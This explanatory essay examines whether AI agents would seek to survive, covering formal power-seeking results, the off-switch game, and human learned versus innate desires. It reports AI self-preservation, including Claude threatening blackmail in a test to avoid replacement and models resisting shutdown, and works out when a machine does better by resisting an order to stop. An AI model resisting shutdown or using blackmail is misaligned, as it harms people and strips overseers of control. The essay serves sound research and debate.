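
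The fuller exchange followed in September 2019, after LeCun posted *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook. Russell replied with a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent receives rewards and its actions determine the probabilities of its next state. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best plan for fetching the coffee must include pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

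A numerical example shows where the two sides differed. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off before it returns. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The difference is only 0.01, but with nothing to weigh against it, the robot presses the button. If its designers subtract even 0.02 for harming a person, pressing the button is worth 0.98 and the robot leaves the person alone.

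LeCun essentially replied that designers would include such a penalty. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that people could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared. He also noted that the robot would have no more reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot because they may retaliate. In the example above, a 2 per cent chance that retaliation would prevent the delivery would make pressing the button a bad choice. Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

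LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. But an animal that lives mostly alone and finds its own fruit has little to gain from dominance, so there is no reason to expect it to seek dominance even if instrumental goals are strong.

The participants' main disagreement became clearer when they discussed Facebook. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun took it as proof that they notice and correct the mistake. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objective right, but that Russell was not, because a failure could threaten humanity's existence.

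Nobody in the exchange refuted Russell's example, and LeCun didn't need to, because it proves only that a goal can be enough to produce self-protection. Mathematicians and philosophers have since tried to work out how often goals have that effect by considering many goals at once.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how many reward functions would make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown. A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s the agent can be in.

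In a simple case, an agent can either enter a shutdown state S at once or go to a junction J and choose between three other end states, A, B and C. It stays for ever in whichever end state it enters. Draw the four rewards R(S), R(A), R(B) and R(C) independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. An agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run will go wherever the reward is highest. Each end state has the same chance of being the best one, so

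P(the best end state is S) = 1/4

P(the best end state lies beyond J) = 3/4

where P means probability. For three reward functions in four, then, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. If n end states lie beyond the junction, the proportion is n/(n + 1), which is 99 in 100 when n is 99. Nothing in the calculation refers to fear or to evolution.

Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't require independent rewards. They start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four end states, and S gets the 10 in only six of them. In a wide class of environments, for any state where the agent could stay for ever, at least as many assignments favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. Turner and colleagues note that the result also applies to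 a robot idling in one spot in a room, so it isn't specific to death. But the robot can pass through that spot and leave, whereas an agent that enters the shutdown state can't leave, so it has to avoid that state altogether if it is to end up elsewhere.

They also define power, as a measure of how well an agent could achieve a range of goals from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

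The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and acts optimally. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into a per-step figure. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state S has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction J has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

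The option with more POWER is usually the best choice, but not always. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path gives access to three end states and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. The first path has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour. So it isn't true by definition that agents do best by seeking power.

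The figure of three in four rests on several assumptions:

- Patience: the agent cares about the distant future. If γ is 0, it compares only the rewards of the next states, S and J, and with J's reward drawn in the same way, shutdown is best half the time.
- Competence: the agent knows its environment and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues caution that systems trained in practice rarely do.
- Ignorance: each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Real designers try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, though they suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour.
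- Counting: the model contains one way of being shut down and three ways of continuing. If the agent could choose between three different shutdown states, the proportion would fall to one half.

An agent may also have no reason to avoid shutdown if it values several end states equally. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 to three of the four end states and 0 to the other. In three of the four possible assignments, shutdown has a reward of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer continuing. Turner and colleagues' mathematics supports a tendency among goals, and they say it does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

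### How strong the tendency is

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops many of these assumptions about the environment and the form of the goal. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its utility function u assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

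Tarsney assumes almost nothing about the agent's utility function u: any reassignment of the same utilities to different outcomes is equally likely, he rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and the agent has probability 0 of valuing all outcomes equally. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if an agent with a random u is at least as likely to choose it as to reject it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

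He applies this to survival by comparing two sets of lotteries. L(dead) contains just one lottery, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. L(alive) contains every lottery the agent could bring about if it survived. With some idealisation, this includes the lottery in L(dead), since a living agent could do nothing. An agent that likes that lottery best is indifferent between living and dying. All other agents strictly prefer to live, so survival is strictly convergent.

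The result is often stronger. Suppose a living agent could shift the probabilities in the death lottery slightly in any direction. By staying alive, it could make whatever outcome it prefers a little more likely. Survival is then absolutely convergent, and the agent would even accept a small risk to survive.

The argument depends heavily on this idealisation. An idle robot takes up space, uses electricity and may have disobeyed the person who wanted it off, so an agent that cares about these effects could prefer shutdown. In most cases that worry people, the agent would also have to resist or deceive its operators to survive. It would then gain some options and lose others, so neither set of lotteries would contain the other.

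Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict what a random agent will do in all such trade-offs. His proof compares two kinds of control. In an example with four outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate an outcome and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers to eliminate the bad one, because its expected utility is then 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers to promote the good one, for an expected utility of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

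This limits the prediction most in a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents have rivals and seeking power has serious drawbacks. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also considered agents with randomly selected desires, and found that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. The bias towards having more choices later still gives survival some indirect support, because a dead agent has none. Gallow also warned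 that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but not tautologies, and that they explain why an agent might give something up to survive.

Gallow and Tarsney differ mostly in emphasis. Both find that random goals favour keeping options open, and neither shows that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Tarsney leaves open the possibility that developers can reliably produce agents whose values make them uninterested in power.

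### When an ideal reasoner would choose death

Some agents with random goals may prefer shutdown. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed how easily the same agent can switch between preferring shutdown and preferring to stay in existence. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses actions to maximise its expected reward. No real machine could run AIXI, but a lack of intelligence can't explain its preferences.

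AIXI predicts what it will observe next, and its probabilities can add up to less than 1. If the probabilities add up to 0.98, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing 0.02 as the agent's estimated probability of dying and observing nothing further. They set the reward at every step after death to 0.

Consider an agent that expects a reward of 0.5 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of staying alive is

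0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9² + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it is alive and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Staying alive is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every living step makes each step worth −0.5 and staying alive worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. Death is still worth 0, so the agent would now seek it, even though its intelligence has not changed.

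Subtracting a constant from the reward usually doesn't change which option is better. If two jobs both last forever and each pays 1 less per step, the better job is still better by the same amount. The subtraction matters here because it applies only while the agent is alive. If it also applied after death, death would be worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and life at −5 would again be better.

Whether an intelligent agent will protect itself therefore depends on how it values a future without itself compared with the futures it could bring about. Russell's robot avoids shutdown because it assigns a value of 1 to a world with coffee and 0 to a world without it. If every minute of operation subtracted some value and fetching the coffee didn't make up for the loss, the robot would prefer to be shut down.

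### When an agent would leave the switch alone

An agent could also accept shutdown because it trusts the person who can switch it off. Russell argued in 2019 that researchers should stop building machines with fixed, known objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2017) had already analysed an alternative.

A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A rational person who knows U will permit the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative.

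Let U be +10 or −10 with equal odds. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the person prevents the bad case. The robot therefore wants the person to keep control of the switch. In general, the advantage of waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is now the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and max picks the larger of two numbers. The first term is the value of letting a rational person choose, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice on its own. The difference is never negative.

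But it can shrink to nothing, and a mistaken person can reverse it. The examples in the table differ in how confident the robot is that U is +10 and how often the person makes the wrong decision.

| Robot's confidence that U is +10 | Person's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 0% | 8 | 9 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 7 |

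In the last row, a fairly confident robot expects to do better by ignoring a person who errs one time in five. But its confidence might be misplaced, and then it would ignore the person when somebody ought to stop it.

The robot's uncertainty also has to be about its own final goal. A machine that knows it wants paperclips may be very unsure what people want, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to them. So the off-switch game describes a kind of agent designers might try to build, but doesn't show that intelligent agents in general would accept correction.

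### Goals with limits

Other critics reject the assumption that an agent has one lasting goal. In a 2026 essay for Human Progress, Boudry points out that no chess engine resists being unplugged just before checkmate, although an unplugged engine can't win. Its goal is limited to one game, or even one move. He thinks designers should give future systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, such as doing a task only while running and subject to further instructions. Designers might also reduce the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown in any way.

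But the engine, unlike Omohundro's robot, has no way to resist, and Boudry's earlier chess example had the same weakness. We can't tell whether the engine is indifferent because its goal is limited or because its abilities are.

Conditional goals also need careful wording. A machine told to "maximise output while you are running" has a reason to keep running if it adds up its output over time, because running longer increases the total. A machine that maximises its average output per hour has no such incentive. A deadline limits the problem but doesn't remove it. A robot that must deliver coffee by five o'clock has a reason to keep working until five, but not afterwards.

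Setting the reward to zero for resistance has a similar weakness. A machine might get a reward of 10 for finishing a task, and 0 if it obeys an order to stop early or is caught resisting one. If its designers would catch it nine times in ten, resisting has an expected reward of 0.1 × 10 = 1, while complying gives 0, so the machine does better by resisting. A larger penalty would fix this example, but a machine could still prevent anyone from giving the order, which the clause doesn't forbid.

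Designers may be able to solve these problems. Boudry is right that nothing forces people to build machines with open-ended goals, but his proposal assumes that a system will end up with the goal its designers wrote down. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but which came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This is some evidence that the model understands what people mean by a goal, though answering a question is different from acting with real power.

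Drexler makes the more basic objection that Bostrom's argument applies to systems that act on final goals, and a system can reason about goals without acting on them. A language model can write a plan for a company without wanting the company to succeed, as a consultant can. Drexler proposes that AI systems draw up plans for people to choose between, while other systems carry out particular tasks with limited authority and resources. He adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. LeCun had made a related point in 2019, saying that existing systems learned an objective in advance and then carried out their task without regard to it.

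### Whether long tasks bring lasting goals

The main reply is that useful agents may not stay like this. The LessWrong post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* states the idea in its title. An agent that works on a project for a month will meet unforeseen obstacles and have to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. From the outside, that persistence looks much like wanting the result. If a shutdown is one of the obstacles, the agent could use the same skill to get around it.

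One participant in the discussion objected that he could devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. Another answered that this changed the question. Somebody who plans a disaster without wanting it still wants something, such as to win the argument. It is harder to say whether a system could solve long and difficult problems without wanting anything. A participant also conceded to the sceptics that language models don't seem to have preferences that remain coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding program is designed to give them some.

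A reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* thinks this is already changing. The reader wrote that AI was only a chatbot a year or so earlier, and that there are now agents that pursue goals for about an hour. The length of task that agents can manage was doubling roughly every seven months, so the reader expected agents with lasting goals and a coherent identity to appear soon. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggests an even faster pace, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. But METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long an AI system keeps a goal. A system could do a week's worth of human work in an afternoon and keep its goal only for that afternoon.

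An agent that works on a task for weeks is less like a chess engine, because it has more to lose from an interruption. But its goal may still end with the task, and an instruction to stop may still outweigh that goal. Some language models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests, but either imitation of human writing or reasoning from a goal could explain this.

### The assumptions that do the work

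Russell was right that the argument requires no survival instinct, and the formal results confirm that an agent that did not evolve could have a reason to protect itself. It would have that reason only if it acted on a goal that shutdown would leave unfinished, and if it preferred what it could still achieve to what would happen without it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed that the second condition can fail even for a perfect reasoner.

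To act on the reason, the agent would also have to be able to prevent the shutdown and care about nothing that outweighed the benefit. An agent that shared people's goals would also need enough confidence in its own judgement to overrule the person trying to shut it down. We can't infer from the mathematics of random goals whether AI systems will meet these conditions, because developers don't choose goals at random and training doesn't always produce the goals they choose.

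## The view that desires are learned

People learn tastes, fears and loyalties from experience and from other people. Some researchers think people learn nearly all their adult desires this way, including the desire to stay alive. Genes still matter on this view, because they build the brain that learns and determine what it finds rewarding.

### Why genes might not specify a fear of death

Alex Turner, who had earlier worked out how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, made the main argument for this view in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He began with a problem for AI designers. Suppose they want a machine to value trees. The machine will learn a concept of a tree from its data, but nobody knows before training which of its parameters will encode the concept. So nobody can write a rule in advance that rewards the machine for thinking about trees.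 Turner argued that genes face the same obstacle:

1. People learn the concept of death, probably in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.
2. The neurons that end up encoding the concept differ from person to person, and genes don't fix which ones they will be.
3. A circuit that frightened people whenever they thought about death would have to connect to those neurons.
4. Genes therefore can't build that circuit directly.
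5. Genes can build circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerves from the eye, for example, run to predictable places. Such a circuit might detect cute faces and trigger a reward.
6. A fear of death must therefore come from learning, which simpler rewards of this kind guide.

Turner applied the same reasoning to caring about one's family and wanting to punish a cheat.

One objection is that the concept of a person may form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, so genes could wire a circuit to it. Turner answered that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit wired for sighted people would miss its target in blind people, who also care about others. He gave a less than 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. By October 2024, he thought there was a 30 per cent chance that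 genes have some access of this kind to learned concepts. He had learned of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a neural network learns about a topic to a chosen part of the network. Genes might steer learning to predictable places in a similar way.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* that genes never need to locate a finished trait. He argued that gene variants that produce more useful fears spread in the same way as variants that build a slightly better spine or retina. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope replied that their point concerned only how a fixed circuit could connect to a concept that the brain learns. This answers Miller's comparison, because spines and retinas aren't learned, but selection might still have produced an indirect connection between such a circuit and a learned concept.

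Imprinting in birds is an example of such a route. A newly hatched chick follows a large moving thing nearby, usually its parent, and learns to recognise it. The genes need to supply only a crude detector, so the chick may follow a human if one appears first. The sexual aversion between kibbutz playmates arises by a similar route. Turner accepts such cases because the circuits respond to sensory cues, but he doubts that any sensory cue could pick out something as abstract as being cheated.

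Another critic in the discussion of Turner's essay proposed that the body links genes to abstract concepts. Animals had chemical systems for dealing with hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the signals from those systems. The thought of an armed stranger can therefore trigger an old bodily response to danger. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

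Turner's argument works well against an innate detector for the thought of death, but is much weaker against an evolved disposition that produces the same result through cues and learning.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner later developed shard theory, an account of how simple rewards could produce adult values. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many repetitions, the person tends to favour plans that include the friend.

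Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. A child's juice shard favours plans that end in juice, while other shards may favour staying close to a parent. The child wants the juice itself rather than activity in the reward system.

The theory could explain why people wish to live even if they have no separate survival shard. Someone who has learned to care about friends, music and a garden has a reason to reject a plan that ends in death, because a dead person has none of those things. This is the reasoning in Russell's coffee example, applied to learned goals. Relief after a few narrow escapes might also teach the person to value safety for its own sake.

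*Shard Theory*, an assessment of how well the theory fits people, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a kind of learning that psychologists have studied for a century. But it found that the theory neglects top-down influences on what people value. For example, a person who becomes a vegetarian after reading about farms may lose interest in dozens of dishes at once, without having had a bad experience with any of them.

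### Byrnes's innate steering circuits

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees that people learn their concepts but thinks innate circuits do more to shape what they want. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and by his estimate makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume, begins life with almost no useful knowledge. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its genetically specified circuits produce some reactions by themselves and send the signals that guide learning.

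Pope and Turner called the innate reward circuitry "crude". Byrnes replied in the discussion of Miller's critique that he would not use that word. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of a simplified programming language, while listing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. For example, a person's liking for the Charles River could come from a sense of beauty, which genes affect, and from experiences such as a first kiss on the riverbank, without any gene for liking that particular river.

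Byrnes also points out that humans have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. These numbers rule out a separate gene for every desire, but that doesn't show that desires without their own gene are learned. A small genome could still specify many desires, just as a short program can produce a very long output.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes uses fear of spiders to explain how an innate circuit could become attached to a learned concept. A circuit in the brainstem responds to a skittering movement by tensing the body and pulling attention to the spider, away from whatever the person was thinking about. Another part of the brain then learns which thoughts accompany the reaction, so that later the word "spider" or a dark corner of the basement can set it off. Byrnes notes that without the shift of attention, a person who was daydreaming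 about Taylor Swift might learn to be afraid of her.

Byrnes thinks a similar process, starting from innate circuits that detect other people, underlies compassion and spite, though he calls his specific proposals speculative. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he traces all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to the innate reward function. So he can agree with Turner that no circuit detects the thought of an injustice and still hold that people care about justice because of how they evolved.

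The same account explains why genetic differences tend to have more effect on behavioural traits as people grow older. Miller raised this finding against shard theory, arguing that genetic differences should matter less with age if genes only set up simple rewards and people learned everything else from experience. Byrnes expects them to matter more, because adults have more control over their experiences. A child who likes solitude has little control over the family's weekends, but an adult can move somewhere quiet and discover how much it suits her. Her genes influence her desire to live there by influencing which experiences she finds rewarding.

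### Capacities that people teach one another

Other people also supply much of a person's experience. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets* that several abilities that look innate are products of teaching and cultural change. Reading is the clearest case. Skilled readers have a brain region that responds strongly to print. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people couldn't read until recently, which is too little time for a reading circuit to have evolved. Instruction must therefore have reshaped a region that evolved for something else.

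Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds developed in a similar way. On her account, genes contribute a more sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a greater general capacity for learning and self-control. Children then learn the more specialised abilities from the people around them.

The evidence has shifted most on imitation. Psychologists long believed that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues reported tests of 106 infants at four ages between one and nine weeks. The infants stuck out their tongues just as often when the adult did something else. Defenders of newborn imitation have disputed the methods, but the result fits Heyes's view that infants have to learn to imitate.

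Her theory is about ways of thinking more than desires, but some desires depend on a way of thinking. To resent an insult, a person has to understand that somebody meant it. If children learn from adults how to recognise intentions, culture helps produce their resentment even if their capacity for anger is innate.

Evidence that cultures differ can also be hard to interpret. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. A contributor to the discussion of Turner's essay cites research from the 1960s in which American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. The researchers suggested that growing up among square corners makes people susceptible to the illusion. The psychologists Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone have since disputed this explanation,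 partly because some other animals appear to see the illusion too.

### What monkeys can learn to fear

Evolutionary psychologists reply that learning can't replace evolved biases, because an animal that could learn anything equally well would learn mostly useless things. Miller adds that calling a desire "learned" tends to discourage people from asking what the learning is for. The psychologist Martin Seligman had already proposed in 1971 that evolution has prepared people to acquire some fears, such as a fear of snakes, more easily than others.

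Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published the best-known test in 1989. Rhesus monkeys from the wild usually fear snakes, while monkeys raised in laboratories usually don't. Cook and Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys, edited so that those monkeys seemed to react with the same kind of terror to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. They then observed how the viewers behaved near these objects, including how readily the viewers reached past them for food. The viewers became afraid of the snake and the crocodile but not of the flowers or the rabbit.

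In further experiments, published in 1990, Cook and Mineka tested whether the monkeys simply noticed snakes more than flowers. They used videos of snakes and flowers as signals in a task with food rewards, and the monkeys learned the task about equally fast with either. The monkeys seemed to be better at learning to fear snakes, but not at learning about snakes in general.

The monkeys had no strong fear of snakes before they watched the videos, so the fear was not fully innate. But the videos could not teach them to fear just any object, so learning alone does not explain the fear either. Byrnes's model can fit both results if an innate detector responds weakly to the shape of a snake and another monkey's alarm strengthens the response. The crocodile result suggests that the bias covers more than snakes, though four objects are too few to show how much more.

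A monkey can also have this fear without any concept of its own death. Cook and Mineka's work therefore supports the idea that monkeys evolved to learn about a particular danger more easily, but it doesn't show how people come to fear dying.

### Motives learned from human text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and people wrote most of the text it learns from. Characters in that text beg for their lives, take revenge and scheme to keep their jobs. To predict what such a character will say next, the model has to learn patterns in how people with those motives behave. It can then produce similar behaviour when prompted. Drexler calls this route from training text to motivated behaviour the mimicry channel.

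Boudry uses the idea in his Human Progress essay to explain a test in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened blackmail. Claude was playing an email agent at a fictional company whose new technology chief planned to replace it. It found evidence in his inbox that he was having an affair and threatened to reveal it unless he cancelled the replacement. Boudry points out that the scenario was full of hints. It described the replacement as a permanent erasure, and sympathetic colleagues wrote as if a friend were about to die. He thinks Claude continued the story as the hints suggested, just as it would have written romance in a romance novel.

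Boudry's explanation that the behaviour is mimicry is plausible, but one scenario can't rule out that the system was reasoning from a goal. He also warns against giving such systems free access to email and bank accounts, since a threat made while playing a role can do as much damage as a sincere one.

Drexler finds it somewhat reassuring that learned patterns, unlike the basic drives of animals, depend on context and that developers can modify them. Shard theory weakens this contrast. If Pope and Turner are right, human values are also learned patterns that particular contexts activate, and people still act on them for decades. For a language model, the important questions are how many contexts activate a pattern and how easily further training removes it.

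Mimicry also complicates the contrast between evolved humans and machines with no evolutionary past. Natural selection shaped the people who wrote a language model's training text, and the model learned from what they wrote about their fears and desires. A model could therefore show a tendency that began with natural selection even though, as Zador and LeCun rightly said, it has no ancestors that fled from predators.

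Training text doesn't give a language model everything that selection produced. A model can learn how hungry people talk without having a stomach or a hypothalamus. Text also contains things that selection did not directly produce, including accounts of martyrs who welcome death and stories about computers that plead to stay switched on, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Self-preserving behaviour in a language model is poor evidence that every intelligent agent would want to survive, because the model has learned from billions of sentences written by creatures that do.

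### What should change if a desire is learned

If people or machines learn a desire, different experience should change it, even if their other goals stay the same. Cook and Mineka found a similar effect in monkeys, whose learned fears depended partly on which video they saw. By contrast, an agent that protects itself only to complete a task should stop when the task ends, whatever its past experience.

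A desire that everyone has could still be learned, because some experiences, such as falling over and feeling pain, are nearly universal. Even behaviour that appears at birth may depend on earlier experience. The biologist Konrad Lorenz treated pecking in newly hatched chicks as innate, but research by Zing-Yang Kuo traced it to movements that chicks make inside the egg. To test whether a desire is learned, researchers have to change the relevant experience, which they often can't do with people.

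People also keep learning, so an early experience may affect a desire only for a while. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes notes that the effects of parenting style tend to fade once children grow up, and that Americans changed their attitudes to gay marriage within their own lifetimes. But some early learning lasts, as childhood phobias and regional accents sometimes do.

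Language models are easier to test because developers can train the same design on different text, and researchers have begun to do so. If mimicry explains a model's resistance to shutdown, a version trained on fewer stories about characters fighting for their lives should resist less on the same task. If it resists just as much, reasoning from a goal becomes a more likely explanation, unless the model could have learned to resist from the remaining text.

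## Do humans have a single instinct for self-preservation?

Cook and Mineka's monkeys could learn to fear a toy snake without having any concept of death. People do have that concept, and when we say that they want to survive, we may mean several things. A swimmer who runs out of breath fights for the surface. Someone lying awake in a safe bed may dread no longer existing. Most people also want to go on living, which they show by saving money and seeing doctors, often without feeling afraid. If one instinct produces all three, losing it should weaken them together, whereas if they have separate causes, a person could lose one and keep the rest.

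### Terror management theory

The best-known theory built on a single survival instinct is terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They drew on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, whose *The Denial of Death* (1973) traced much of human culture to the refusal to accept mortality. *The greedy I that gives*, a paper on charitable donations, sets out the theory's premises, and the full argument runs as follows:

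1. Humans share with other animals an evolved desire to stay alive, which serves the copying of their genes.
2. Only humans understand that they will certainly die.
3. The desire and the knowledge together create a potential for overwhelming anxiety.
4. People keep this anxiety down with beliefs they get from their culture, such as that life has a meaning and that they are valuable members of a lasting group.
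5. When something reminds people of death, they therefore defend those beliefs more strongly.

Psychologists have tested the last step many times in the laboratory. *On the compatibility of terror management theory*, written by the theory's defenders, counted over 300 supporting studies by 2007. But thinking about death might lead a person to defend her country more warmly for reasons unrelated to a survival instinct. *Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory*, a review sympathetic to the theory, acknowledges that until recently few researchers had tested the third step, that awareness of death makes people anxious. It describes newer experiments in which reminders of death made some people anxious.

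### Why selection might not build a general wish to live

The evolutionary psychologists Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos David Navarrete argued in *Reports of My Death Anxiety Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2006) that natural selection builds specific responses to specific dangers, not a general instinct to survive. An animal can't just follow the instruction "stay alive", because staying alive takes different actions in different situations, such as backing away from a cliff, freezing when a hawk passes, spitting out rotten meat and looking for food when hungry. Each response needs its own cue. Tooby and Cosmides used similar reasoning to explain why animals don't aim directly at having descendants. Selection also doesn't always favour staying alive, as the honeybee's fatal sting shows.

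Kirkpatrick and Navarrete also objected to the idea that people evolved ways of suppressing their anxiety about death. Anxiety is useful because it keeps animals away from danger, so an animal that soothed itself with comforting beliefs could come to harm. If the anxiety had been crippling, selection could have weakened it instead of adding a second system to suppress it. *Is terror management theory dying?*, a 2007 Cognition and Culture blog post, reports the same doubt from a writer on the psychology of religion.

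To get from the first step to the third, the theory needs something that reacts to the thought of death itself. Treating "survival instinct" as shorthand for all these specific responses doesn't provide this, because hunger and a fear of heights don't conflict with the knowledge that one will die at ninety. Turner argued that genes couldn't build the kind of innate detector the theory needs. But the thought of dying could become frightening through learning, as the word "spider" does in Byrnes's account, in which case people would have death anxiety without a general survival instinct.

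The critics also needed to explain why reminders of death would make people more loyal to their group. In *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges* (2005), Navarrete and Daniel Fessler proposed that many serious threats, not only death, make people think about their allies. Someone in trouble needs help, and agreeing with the group is a way to keep its support. The theory's defenders complained that this alternative lets almost any threat trigger almost any judgement that might benefit some unspecified coalition. This criticism is fair, because such a broad account is hard to refute, but "survival instinct" is hardly more precise.

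### The central experiment and its replications

Both sides were trying to explain an effect that may be much smaller than they thought. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Greenberg and his colleagues had American students write about their own death or about a neutral topic. The students then judged the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and the other criticising it. Those who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly.

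Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated this experiment at 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. To test whether earlier failures had come from a lack of expertise, some laboratories used a procedure prepared with advice from the original researchers, while others designed their own. Overall, the experimental and control groups differed by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. A 2010 meta-analysis of published experiments had put the average effect at roughly 0.8.

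Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's plan required, and said the effect reappeared when they applied the plan more strictly. Other researchers then reanalysed the data many times, varying which laboratories they included and how large an effect they expected beforehand. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*.

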